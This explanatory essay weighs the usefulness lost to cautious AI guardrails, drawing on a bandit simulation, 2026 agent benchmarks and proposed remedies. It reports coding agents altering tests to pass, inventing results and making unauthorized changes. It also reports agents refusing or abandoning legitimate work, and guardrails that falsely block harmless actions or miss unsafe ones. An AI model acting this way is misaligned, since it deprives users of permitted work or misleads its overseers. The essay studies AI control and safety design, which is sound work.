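The simulation is a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several arms without knowing their average rewards. This one has ten arms, and an episode lasts up to 25 steps. Each arm has a random selection of ten possible features. The agent can see each arm's features but doesn't know which ones increase the reward. Each feature that does adds 1 to an arm's average reward, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Since each of the ten features may or may not increase the reward, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, hypotheses, which all start with the same prior weight.

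If a payout exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at about 4, the average reward they would expect the best of the ten arms to have. The chance of an explosion on each pull is about 0.1 percent for an arm with an average reward of 1, 2 percent for an average of 2, 15 percent for 3, and 50 percent for 4. The researchers chose this design to imitate cases in which what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

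The agent picks arms at random but favors those with higher expected rewards, and it updates its posterior after every reward. Before each choice, a guardrail removes the arms it rates as too dangerous. If no arm is left, the episode ends.

Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails. One uses the worst-case rule, and another uses the averaging rule. The third uses the estimate from the independent-data result, which is the harm probability under the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm. The fourth is given the true hypothesis, to show what a guardrail with perfect knowledge would achieve.

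### Deaths and rewards

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and recorded how often the agent died in an explosion and how much reward it earned. With a small enough harm threshold C, the cheating guardrail allowed almost no deaths. At C = 0.1 it allowed many, because the risks it permitted on each pull add up over 25 pulls.

The averaging rule prevented all deaths when C was small. When C was larger, the agent died frequently. It also generally earned less reward than it did under the cheating guardrail, because the averaging rule was applied without knowledge of which features give reward.

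Under the worst-case rule, the results depended strongly on the plausibility cut-off α. With α near 1, the plausible set contains little more than the top hypothesis, so the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent often died. Taking more risk earned more reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 reward began to fall again at high α because so many episodes ended early in an explosion. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, even when C was raised, and both deaths and rewards were low. At middling values of α, the worst-case rule performed much like the averaging rule, sometimes doing better on both reward and deaths and sometimes worse on both.

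Bengio and colleagues show most of these results as graphs, with few exact figures, but readers can calculate from the set-up what each rule does at the first step, before the agent has seen a payout. All the hypotheses have equal weight at that point, so the plausible set contains 1/α hypotheses. If α is 1/1,024 or less, the set contains all of them, including the one under which every feature pays. Under that hypothesis, an arm's average reward equals its number of features. At C = 0.1, the worst-case rule therefore permits only arms with at most two features, and a typical arm has five.

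| C | Rule | Most features a permitted arm can have | Episodes with at least one permitted arm | Harmless arms blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Averaging | 4 | 99% | 43% |
| 0.1 | Worst-case | 2 | 43% | 90% |
| 0.01 | Averaging | 2 | 43% | 82% |
| 0.01 | Worst-case | 1 | 10% | 96% |

"Harmless" here means that the arm's true risk is below C, so the last column is the rate of false blocks. At C = 0.01, the worst-case rule ends nine out of ten episodes before the agent pulls any arm. The averaging rule also blocks many harmless arms, but it leaves the agent with at least one permitted arm far more often. However, about a fifth of the arms it permits at the first step have a true risk above C, whereas the worst-case rule permits no such arms.

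The agent also learns little from the arms that pass the worst-case rule. Pulling an arm gives evidence only about the features that arm has, and a permitted arm has at most one or two. The guardrail permits an arm with no features, but its average reward is zero and the agent learns nothing from pulling it.

The same calculation explains why the guardrail based on the independent-data result was about as conservative as the worst-case rule with a small α. When all weights are equal, the hypothesis that predicts the most harm has the largest product of weight and harm. The theorem behind that guardrail also assumes independent data and distinct hypotheses, and the bandit satisfies neither assumption.

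The guarantee did not cover the settings that left the agent free to act. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, it requires α to be below δ/1,024. Any α that small puts all 1,024 in the plausible set at the start, so the worst-case rows of the table apply to every setting with a guarantee. With α = 0.1, the plausible set starts with only ten hypotheses, chosen by an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

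### How often the bound was high enough

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the highest harm probability in the plausible set equaled or exceeded the true probability. For this test, they switched off the guardrail and the explosions and had the agent choose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes.

The theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 1,024α in this set-up. That is about 90 percent for α = 0.0001, but it is negative for any α above about 0.001, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. At these larger values, the bound did much better than the theory required.

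The high overall success rate came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of one half, which the researchers examined separately, the bound was usually too low when α was large. One likely reason is that the estimate for a nearly safe arm has little room to be too low, since no probability is below zero, while the estimate for a very dangerous arm has much more. A guardrail designer who looked only at the overall rate might choose an α that fails on the actions the guardrail is supposed to stop.

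### What a small bandit leaves out

The bandit is easier than a real deployment in several ways. The true hypothesis is always among those the agent considers, the agent learns at once whether its action did harm, and inference is exact. The arms also share features, so the agent can learn about a dangerous arm by pulling a safe one. An agent that maintains servers would have far more hypotheses to consider, and might not find out for months that someone needed a file it had deleted.

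In other ways the bandit exaggerates how much usefulness is lost. Its reward and harm rise together, so a rule that blocks the riskiest arms always blocks the ones with the highest reward. But when an agent is choosing which old backup folder to delete, the one that frees the most space isn't necessarily the most dangerous to delete. The bandit also has no mentor to take over when the guardrail has rejected every arm, whereas a company could have an administrator make the decision and let the agent carry on.

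These differences have opposite effects, and the experiment was not designed to measure their size. It shows that the worst-case rule can be nearly useless even when a computer applies it perfectly, but it cannot provide a false-block rate for a real agent.

### Earlier experience with worst-case planning

Researchers found that extreme caution can backfire long before anyone proposed a guardrail of this kind. Cohen and Hutter trace the idea of pessimism to a 1994 learning method by Heger that maximizes the worst return an agent could get. In 2003, Gaskett tested pessimism this extreme and found that it did more harm than good. This is plausibly because almost every plan could end in disaster, so an agent that considers only the worst outcome has little basis for choosing between plans.

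Gaskett proposed a milder version in which the agent assumes that at each future step it will, with some fixed probability, take the worst available action instead of the best one. The designer can adjust the pessimism by changing this probability, but small changes have large effects on long plans. If the worst action always forfeits all future reward, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 percent of its value when the probability is 1 percent. When the probability is 10 percent, the reward keeps less than 0.003 percent of its value, and the agent has almost no reason to pursue it.

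Two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui, limited the pessimism in another way. Their methods start from estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each result, and plan for the worst case within a margin of error around those estimates. Cohen and Hutter object that the estimates have to be roughly right everywhere, including in states where things go wrong, so an agent would have to enter the states it is trying to avoid to obtain them.

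In a 2004 paper, Bertsimas and Sim called the loss from such protection "the price of robustness" and measured it in several optimization problems. The slides *The price of robustness* (2020) present one of these problems, choosing the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. Each item has a listed weight between 20 and 29, but its real weight may be up to 10 percent higher or lower.

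Full protection, which assumes that every item is as heavy as it could be, reduces the value of the load by 5.5 percent. Bertsimas and Sim's method instead protects against a chosen number of items being at their heaviest together. With that number set at 37, the chance of exceeding the weight limit is at most 0.57 percent, and the load loses only 1.54 percent of its value. Accepting that small risk avoids almost three quarters of the loss in value under full protection.

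This result offers some hope that a little less caution would make a guardrail much more useful, but the two problems differ in two important ways. Even full protection sacrifices little value in the loading problem, because no item can be more than 10 percent too heavy and the planner can leave out the least valuable ones. An alarmist hypothesis can overstate risk without any such limit, and in the backup folder example its estimate of the risk of a deletion was 300 times the true figure. The many separate errors in the loading problem are also unlikely to all be unfavorable at once, whereas a guardrail's errors do not average out because the uncertainty is about which single hypothesis is true.

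### Guardrails on AI agents

In 2026, several groups measured how much guardrails reduce the usefulness of working AI agents. The guardrails' error rates are the best available evidence on how often a safety check disrupts ordinary work. They cannot confirm or refute the theory behind Bayesian worst-case rules, because none of these guardrails assigns posterior weights to hypotheses or searches for the most alarming plausible one.

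In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) analyzed 461 records of coding agents misbehaving and condensed them into 15 written rules for a coding agent. For example, an agent fixing a bug exposed by a failing test must repair the program and may not change the test to make it pass, unless the task asks for a change to the test. The system adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions but does not intercept its actions, so any refusal is the agent's own decision about what the rules require.

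Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks, running each task three times with the rules and three times without them. Every task combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The ideal agent would deal with the problem and finish the legitimate work.

The rules cut the share of runs with abnormal behavior, such as unauthorized changes or invented results, from 69.0 to 26.7 percent and raised complete successes from 21.7 to 35.0 percent. But the agent also refused, skipped or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the 300 runs with the rules, and in none of the runs without them.

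Three reviewers also judged what effect the rules had on each run. They concluded that the rules had cost the agent some harmless work in 55 of the 300 runs:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no harmless work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some harmless work lost | 29 |
| Harmless work lost and nothing gained | 25 |
| Less safe | 6 |
| Less safe and harmless work lost | 1 |
| No effect | 139 |

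The rules made the agent safer in 129 runs and blocked harmless work in 55, and some runs fell into both groups. The agent finished all its legitimate work in 42 percent of runs with the rules, compared with 49 percent without them, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The loss might be smaller in everyday use, because every test task contained a planted problem that could prompt the agent to stop. All the runs also used the same software project, and the reviewers could tell which runs had the rules.

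*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss with guardrails written as program code. These "symbolic" guardrails check definite conditions. For instance, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the program checks that the ticket belongs to the customer asking. If the check fails, the program blocks the cancellation and returns a message naming the requirement the agent broke.

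The researchers tried this on three sets of tasks:

| Tasks | Number | Model | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 50 | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% | No |
| Airline customer service | 50 | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% | No |
| In-car assistant | 100 | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% | Yes |
| Medical records | 300 | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% | Yes |

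Success rates rose in every row. The agents had the same requirements in their instructions either way, but without the guardrails they broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20 to 52 percent of the tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the guardrails helped because a blocked agent learned what was wrong and tried something else instead of finishing with the wrong result. But in the airline tasks with GPT-5, the difference was only one task out of 50, and a test that small could easily miss a modest loss. A version of the medical agent with more general tools and no guardrails succeeded 64 percent of the time, and the agent with guardrails did not do significantly better.

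These guardrails reduce usefulness so little mainly because they rarely have to deal with uncertainty. A program can look up who owns a ticket without considering whether the records are misleading, and it will block a harmless action only if the records are wrong or the rule is bad. The worst-case rule is for questions that no lookup can settle, such as whether anyone will ever need an old folder.

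Even within these three sets of tasks, Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce only 74 percent of the requirements. One requirement it could not enforce was that the airline agent not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. They note that a designer could make this checkable by blocking compensation until the customer's reply exactly matched the word "compensation." But that rule would also block compensation for a customer who wrote "I'd like some of my money back." Cautious rules produce such false blocks when the real requirement depends on judgment.

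*OSGuard* comes closest to measuring a false-block rate for single actions. It includes 49 actions from ordinary tasks, all of which human annotators considered appropriate. Used as guardrails, Gemini 3 Pro Preview blocked none of these actions, GPT 5.1 blocked 6 (12 percent), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 13 (27 percent). Newer models have since overtaken all three, so current rates may be lower.

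A guardrail can have a low rate of false blocks because it blocks very little. *OSGuard* also tested DeAction, an existing guardrail, using the same Claude model. DeAction wrongly blocked about 4 percent of the ordinary actions, compared with 27 percent for the simpler guardrail. But it recognized just 21 percent of the unsafe actions in the full benchmark as unsafe, while the simpler guardrail recognized 48 percent. DeAction may have blocked some of the other unsafe actions as unrelated to the task.

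Results were similar when the Gemini guardrail supervised an agent through 45 complete tasks, each with a planted hazard. Without the guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent still finished 28 safely, and the number finished unsafely fell to 15. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had finished safely without it.

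### How small errors add up over a task

A false-block rate that looks low for one action can be high for a whole task. If errors were independent, only about 37 percent of 100-step tasks would proceed without a false block at the 1 percent rate considered earlier. For ten-step tasks, the share would be about 27 percent at the 12 percent rate that *OSGuard* found for GPT 5.1, and about 5 percent at Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate.

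Real errors tend to cluster, so they affect fewer tasks but make those tasks harder to finish. For example, a guardrail that misidentifies a folder's purpose will probably reject every attempt to delete it.

The 1 percent figure is close to what Dai and Wang's results imply. Their agent averaged 22.7 tool calls per run with the rules, and lost harmless work in 55 of 300 runs. If each call had carried the same independent risk of such a loss, that risk would have been about 0.9 percent. This conversion is rough because the rules influenced the agent's decisions rather than blocking individual calls.

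Gemini's perfect score on 49 actions does not rule out a false-block rate of 1 percent either. A guardrail with that rate would make no mistakes on 49 harmless actions about 61 percent of the time. The rate would have to be about 0.1 percent for 90 percent of 100-step tasks to proceed without a false block. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take nearly 3,000 harmless actions with no false blocks, about 60 times as many as *OSGuard* used.

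### Why most blocks can be false

The share of a guardrail's blocks that are mistaken depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches every harmful action but also blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will correctly block 100 and wrongly block 9,999. About 99 percent of its blocks are mistaken, even though it classifies about 99 percent of all actions correctly.

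This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their actions should be blocked. Of the 324 single actions in *OSGuard*, 244 are unsafe or unrelated to the task. On these actions, the same hypothetical guardrail would make about one false block for every 300 correct ones. On a company's servers, where nearly everything the agent does is routine, it would make about 100 false blocks for every correct one.

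The guardrail may still be worth having. If each false block costs the company a dollar in delay, the guardrail is worthwhile as long as the harm it prevents would cost more than about 100 dollars on average, and losing customer records would cost far more than that. A stricter rule is harder to justify. If a guardrail blocked 90 percent of harmless actions, as the worst-case rule does at the bandit's first step with C = 0.1, it would make about 9,000 false blocks for every harmful action it stopped.

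## What lowers the cost, and what is given up in exchange?

A designer can make a cautious system more useful by letting it ask a mentor, compare the harm from acting with the harm from doing nothing, adjust its caution as results come in, or replace a blocked action with a safer one. Each of these methods either weakens the guarantee or shifts the burden to someone else.

### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why an agent may need outside help. The agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which. An agent that guesses has an even chance of choosing the bad one, while an agent that follows the worst-case rule takes neither. A mentor who knows which action is good can show the agent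 with one demonstration.

The agent that Cohen and Hutter designed defers to its mentor when its estimate of the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero. Both values lie between 0 and 1, and in one version the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the mentor's estimated value is 0.8 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent defers with a probability of 15 percent. If the gap narrows to 0.01, the probability drops to 0.5 percent. Because the margin can be arbitrarily small, the agent sometimes defers even when the mentor's advantage is slight.

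In the long run, the agent does at least about as well as its mentor and defers to it less and less often. Suppose instead that the mentor kept doing better by some fixed amount. The agent would keep deferring and seeing the results of the mentor's actions. Its most probable hypotheses would all come to predict those results correctly, so the worst-case value of copying the mentor would rise to the true value. Since the agent picks the plan with the highest worst-case value, it would then do at least as well as the mentor, which contradicts the supposition. Once the mentor has no advantage, X rarely exceeds Y, so the agent gradually stops deferring.

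The agent can also do better than its mentor. In the coin-flip example, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2, so a mentor who tosses a fair coin averages 3/4. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. The proof relies on the agent valuing early rewards more than late ones. If it chose tails and then alternated, the larger rewards would always come second and its value would be slightly below 3/4, so it must choose extra heads to match the mentor. The guaranteed improvement is small. If each step's reward counts for 90 percent as much as the previous one's, the proof shows that the agent chooses heads at least 51 percent of the time in the long run. It may well choose heads far more often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

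Cohen and Hutter conclude that pessimism is "not crippling" to the pursuit of reward. They show that a pessimistic agent will not fall short of its mentor forever, but not how long it will take to catch up. An agent that deferred on each of its first million steps would be consistent with their results. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that they would have preferred finite bounds, but explain that nobody can bound an agent's total losses in a completely general environment, because it may contain traps the agent cannot escape. They also have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

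The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current state, however bad that is. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* objects that an agent already in Hell, where every action is equally bad, passes such a test. Cohen and Hutter's separate safety theorem shows that the agent is unlikely to end up there, but only at extreme levels of pessimism, where it is likely to need the mentor most.

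An agent that merely matches its mentor is still worth having if it saves the mentor's time, so the number of questions matters. Cohen and colleagues bound it for their imitation learner, which asks the demonstrator whenever its plausible models leave some probability unassigned. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited run is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³,

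where w is the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Since the sum is finite, questions must become rarer, although they may never stop. The bound limits cubes because the system learns about the demonstrator only on the steps when it asks, so each squared disagreement counts in proportion to the chance of asking.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner had about half a million models of the demonstrator and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. About three steps in eight involved a client and so required a decision, and the learner asked a question on about 4 percent of those.

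The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this result. If the models start with equal weights, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. No cubed probability can exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out until the run has lasted longer than that many steps. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better bound is possible. Their example suggests that deferral can reduce usefulness only slightly when the true model is on a fairly short list, but a guardrail for a company's servers would have a much longer list.

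### Measuring harm against doing nothing

Some risk exists whatever the system does. If a failing disk gives a company a 2 percent chance of losing data this week, a guardrail that counts this risk and has a harm threshold of 1 percent will block every action, including reading a log file.

Bengio and colleagues, in their work on a disinterested predictor, avoid this by counting only the harm that an output adds. Their guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by a set amount compared with abstaining. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so a rise of 0.69 doubles the odds.

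This can be either more or less strict than a fixed threshold. The table applies both rules to actions on the company's servers, with illustrative risks:

| Case | Risk if the agent abstains | Risk if it acts | Threshold of 0.01 | Block if the odds double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a log on a failing disk | 2% | 2% | Block | Permit |
| Deleting the backup folder | 0.05% | 0.75% | Permit | Block |
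| A change with a negligible risk | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | Permit | Block |
| A repair during a crisis | 20% | 30% | Block | Permit |

Comparing the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining removes false blocks caused by risks that are present whatever the agent does. Suppose that under one plausible hypothesis a healthy disk has a 30 percent chance of failing, regardless of the agent's action. A worst-case rule with a fixed threshold would block every action. If the rule compared acting with abstaining under each hypothesis, the 30 percent would appear on both sides and cancel. The comparison does not help with the twin hypothesis about the backup folder, under which harm follows only if the agent deletes it. Hypotheses that match the real world except that one unprecedented action leads to disaster also still cause false blocks.

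A limit on each release also does not limit the total risk. If ten releases each multiply the odds of harm by 1.9, together they multiply the odds by about 600. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on how much risk the whole deployment adds compared with a system that always abstains.

Comparing an action's risk with the risk of doing nothing helps when inaction is harmful. If leaving a full disk alone would probably crash the server, clearing it lowers the estimated risk, and the guardrail permits any action that does so. But when inaction is already risky, the comparison also makes dangerous actions look acceptable. In the crisis example, the guardrail permits an action that adds ten percentage points of risk.

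The measure also treats constant abstention as perfectly safe, because a system that never acts adds no harm. The measure leaves out people who lose data that the agent could have saved.

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) measure harm by counting the individuals who are worse off than they would have been under a reference action. In their example, four patients each face two treatment decisions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Using surgery only the first time lowers the total to 29 and the rate of harm to one in four.

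The harm rate depends on the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, which cannot be estimated from the data because nobody sees the same patient under both. Suppose surgery improves the average outcome by 1, and outcomes under each treatment follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. By Li and colleagues' formula, surgery harms about 1 percent of patients if the correlation is 0.9, and about 30 percent if it is −0.9. They recommend checking how conclusions change over a plausible range of correlations.

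Bengio and colleagues' comparison does not need this correlation, because it uses only the overall probability of harm in each case, so harm caused and harm prevented can cancel out. If a clean-up endangers one customer's records but protects another's, the chance that somebody loses data may not change, in which case the guardrail will permit the clean-up.

### Adjusting caution from results

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, do without posterior weights altogether. A single number, λ, sets how boldly the system acts. After each step the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates λ by the rule

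new λ = old λ + η × (ε − loss),

where ε is the target for the average loss and η sets the speed of adjustment. If ε is 0.01 and a harmful step has a loss of 1, each harmless step raises λ by 0.01η and each harmful one lowers it by 0.99η. It therefore takes 99 harmless steps to undo the caution that follows one harmful step.

The method assumes that some setting, λ_safe, is cautious enough. If the system stays at or below it for K steps, its average loss over those steps must be within the target. Lekeufack and colleagues then prove that after t steps, for any t of at least K, the average loss is at most

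ε + ((starting λ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

The proof tracks how λ changes. Losses above the target lower λ, but λ cannot fall far below λ_safe because losses there are within the target. Total losses can therefore exceed the target total by only a fixed amount, so the most by which the average loss can exceed the target shrinks as t grows. This holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses.

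Lekeufack and colleagues suggest a version in which λ limits the predicted loss of each action, much like an adjustable harm threshold C. The limit would rise after each harmless step until the folder's deletion went ahead, so an alarmist hypothesis could not block the deletion indefinitely.

They tested the controller on a simulated robot that had to cross a busy area without hitting pedestrians, whose movements came from a real video:

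| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | 8.6 seconds | Yes |
| Avoids every position in a prediction set, three settings | 24.7–27.2 seconds | Yes, in all three |
| Conformal controller, slowest adjustment | 20.0 seconds | Yes |
| Conformal controller, three faster adjustments | 16.2–17.4 seconds | No |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | No |

The prediction-set planner responded to any wrong forecast by widening its sets, even when the pedestrian was far away. Sometimes this left no path, so the robot stood still, and pedestrians occasionally ran into it. The conformal controller was faster because it became more cautious only when people were close. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single video.

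The method suits harms that are frequent and tolerable. In another simulation, a factory robot adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt and kept failed grasps within 5 percent while still picking up many items. The method cannot protect against a harm that must never happen. A target of 1 percent over a million actions allows 10,000 harmful ones, and a single catastrophe adds only one in a million to the average. If bolder settings cause more harm, the controller will keep relaxing until harm occurs at about the target rate, because harm is its signal to stop.

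Setting ε to zero does not solve this. The system then never becomes less cautious, and the theorem rules out all harm only if the system starts at a setting the designer already knows is perfectly safe.

Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a version that calibrates λ on past cases before deployment and limits the expected loss on the next similar case. For a limit of one in a million, it needs at least 999,999 past cases, even if none of them involved harm.

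Plaut and colleagues point out more generally that standard learning theory requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which allows any number of serious mistakes. For example, a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe on each of a million steps is a small average loss, but it means about 1,000 expected catastrophes if the run continues after each one. Their mentor-based guarantee covers the total added risk instead.

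### Replacing a blocked action

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that refusing to act often doesn't solve the problem. A system that stops steering a fast car as it approaches an obstacle may cause a crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, combines a monitor with a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor rejects an action.

The monitor starts from a measure of distance to failure, such as the gap between a car and the nearest obstacle, or between a shopper's budget and the total in the cart. For each proposed action, it estimates how close the system would come to failure by taking that action and then doing everything possible to stay safe. The monitor allows the action if the system could still avoid failure. This reduces unnecessary blocks. For example, a car may drive towards an obstacle as long as it has time to turn away. Pandya and colleagues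 trained the monitor and the fallback policy together in simulators, using a small language model.

In simulated driving, each policy first controlled the car throughout. ReGuard's policy reached the goal in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A version with access to the exact positions of the car and obstacles succeeded in 85.2 percent and failed in 13.2 percent. The best of five general-purpose models without special training, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5 percent, although newer models might do better. The advantage was smaller in a shopping task, where ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget, the same as GPT-4o.

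Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise other models as they drove, and compared it with a guardrail that stopped the car when it detected danger. The stopping guardrail had the lowest failure rate because it ended the simulation before a crash could happen, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all the models it supervised.

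A fallback can also work by giving advice. When ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, successful runs rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent and failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent. A second simulated driver, who listened only to urgent warnings, still failed in 57.1 percent of runs with ReGuard's advice. The researchers had supplied ReGuard with the correct maneuver, so this experiment tested how well its advice could persuade a driver, not whether it could choose the maneuver itself.

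The monitor wrongly blocked only about 1 percent of the actions from which the best available policy could have recovered. But it caught only 56 percent of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to recover. It overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, whereas a pessimistic bound should underestimate it. An 18.8 percent failure rate is also far too high for a guardrail against serious harms.

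Training requires a simulator that reports failures reliably, which Pandya and colleagues describe as an open challenge in many settings. A fallback that works in the simulator may not work in practice if the simulator omits something important, such as the forgotten program that reads the backup folder. They note that when one description fits several states of the world, a stricter version could require safety in all of them. This would restore some of the worst-case rule's protection, but also some of its false blocks.

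A designer can keep the original guarantee by making the replacement pass the worst-case rule too. For example, the agent could move the backup folder to archive storage instead of deleting it. Even if the folder holds the only copy of important records, they would still exist, so the risk of the move might be below 0.01 under every plausible hypothesis. The company would pay a small storage fee and get its disk space back. This works only if a reversible alternative exists, and there is none for sending an email or announcing a price.

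### Who pays, and what remains guaranteed

The four remedies preserve different parts of the worst-case rule's limit on the harm probability of every permitted action:

| Remedy | Who bears the remaining cost | What survives of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a mentor | The employer, through staff time and delays | Protection from the agent's own actions, but not from the mentor's |
| Measuring harm against doing nothing | People whom a blocked action would have helped | A limit on added harm, if the estimates are accurate |
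| Adjusting caution from results | People harmed while the system adjusts | A limit on average loss, but none on any single harm |
| Replacing a blocked action | The developer who builds the simulator, and anyone harmed by what it leaves out | Nothing proven, unless the replacement also passes the worst-case rule |

If a single mistake would be intolerable, the best choice is for the agent to look for a replacement action that passes the worst-case rule and ask a mentor when there is none. How much of the mentor's time this takes depends on how often the agent has to ask. Suppose an agent proposes a million harmless actions, no blocked action has a suitable replacement, and a mentor needs five minutes to review each blocked action. If the guardrail blocks 1 percent of the actions, the reviews take about 830 hours. If it blocks 90 percent, as the worst-case rule did at the first step of the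 bandit simulation with C = 0.1, they take 75,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 40 people.

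## Would a system this cautious be adopted?

A company that needs 40 people to review its agent's blocked actions may well buy a less cautious agent instead. Critics argue more generally that a system safe enough for dangerous work has to be so cautious that it blocks many useful actions. Buyers and developers would then choose a more useful system, and the cautious one would protect nobody because it would go unused.

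If the argument is right, lost usefulness also makes the world less safe. If all agents are equally risky, a guardrail that prevents 99 percent of the harm from agents it runs on, but runs on only 1 percent of them, prevents about 1 percent of all harm. One that prevents half the harm and runs on half the agents prevents 25 percent.

### Where the argument comes from

AI safety researchers call the disadvantages of making a system safe its "alignment tax". Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, divided these into lost performance, extra development expense and delay before release in his 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. False blocks are a form of lost performance.

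Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI safety needs guaranteed safe AI, the family of proposals that includes pessimistic harm bounds, and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Zac Hatfield-Dodds disagrees in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, but he calls doing this instead of building generally capable AI "uncompetitive". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists his talk as one of the two most substantive critiques.

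A commenter in an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal raises a concern closer to false blocks. If a cautious world model could not tell safe code from code with zero-days (security holes that a program's makers do not yet know about), the commenter writes, nobody would ever be able to run any code.

The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, describes two further objections to LawZero's predictor. One is that people want agents and the predictor isn't one. The other is that frontier models improve so fast and cost so much to match that the predictor may arrive too late to matter.

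Hatfield-Dodds objects to replacing general AI with verified tools, which sacrifices much more than adding a guardrail to an agent. Of these criticisms, only the zero-day comment is about a system that refuses too much.

### How much caution does safety require?

The answer depends on how severe the possible harm is. If the worst an agent can do is lose a folder that somebody could recreate in an afternoon, a 1 percent threshold may be safe enough. The tiny thresholds that make clearing an action so slow are for harms that must not happen even once in a million actions.

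Most of an agent's actions cannot cause harm of that kind. Suppose 1 percent of its actions could, and the designer applies the worst-case rule only to those. Even if the rule falsely blocks 90 percent of them, the agent loses only 0.9 percent of its actions. But the designer has to know which actions are dangerous, and a few blocked actions can still stop a whole task.

Caution also reduces usefulness less when a system can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The coded guardrails on airline and medical agents caused no measurable loss because they checked facts that a program could look up. The zero-day comment describes a system that lacks the knowledge to tell them apart and can only refuse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that more data and computing power would improve both the performance and the safety of LawZero's proposed system. That should reduce false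 blocks wherever evidence can separate the hypotheses, but it would not help with a twin hypothesis that differs from the truth only about an action nobody has tried.

So the argument applies most strongly to a worst-case rule that covers every action and a very wide range of hypotheses, and that has to prevent catastrophes. It is much weaker when applied to caution in general.

### Do buyers choose the more useful system?

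Safety can be part of what makes a system useful. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on human feedback in 2022, the models scored lower on some standard language tests, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax. Yet human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because the smaller model followed instructions better.

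Some companies may also be choosing between a cautious agent and no agent. In Patriquin (2026), *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, Andrew Nathaniel Forde, head of AI research at KPMG Canada, says potentially catastrophic failures have kept companies from adopting AI throughout their operations. For such a company, an agent that completes 80 percent of its harmless actions is better than none. But if the company would trust an agent with a milder guardrail, the cautious agent has to compete with that one.

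Buyers may also misjudge the benefit because it is hard to see. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, and its guardrail falsely blocks 20 percent of them and prevents one harmful event per million actions. Staff will see 200 false blocks every day, but the guardrail will prevent a harmful event only about once every 1,000 days, and they may not realize that it did. A manager who judges the guardrail by daily experience will want to turn it off, even if it is worth having.

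### When a guardrail is worth its cost

Leaving aside what it costs to run, a guardrail is worth having when

f × v < Δp × L,

where f is the share of actions it falsely blocks, v is the average value lost with each false block, Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm per action, and L is the loss if harm occurs. The left side is the expected usefulness lost per action, and the right side is the expected harm prevented.

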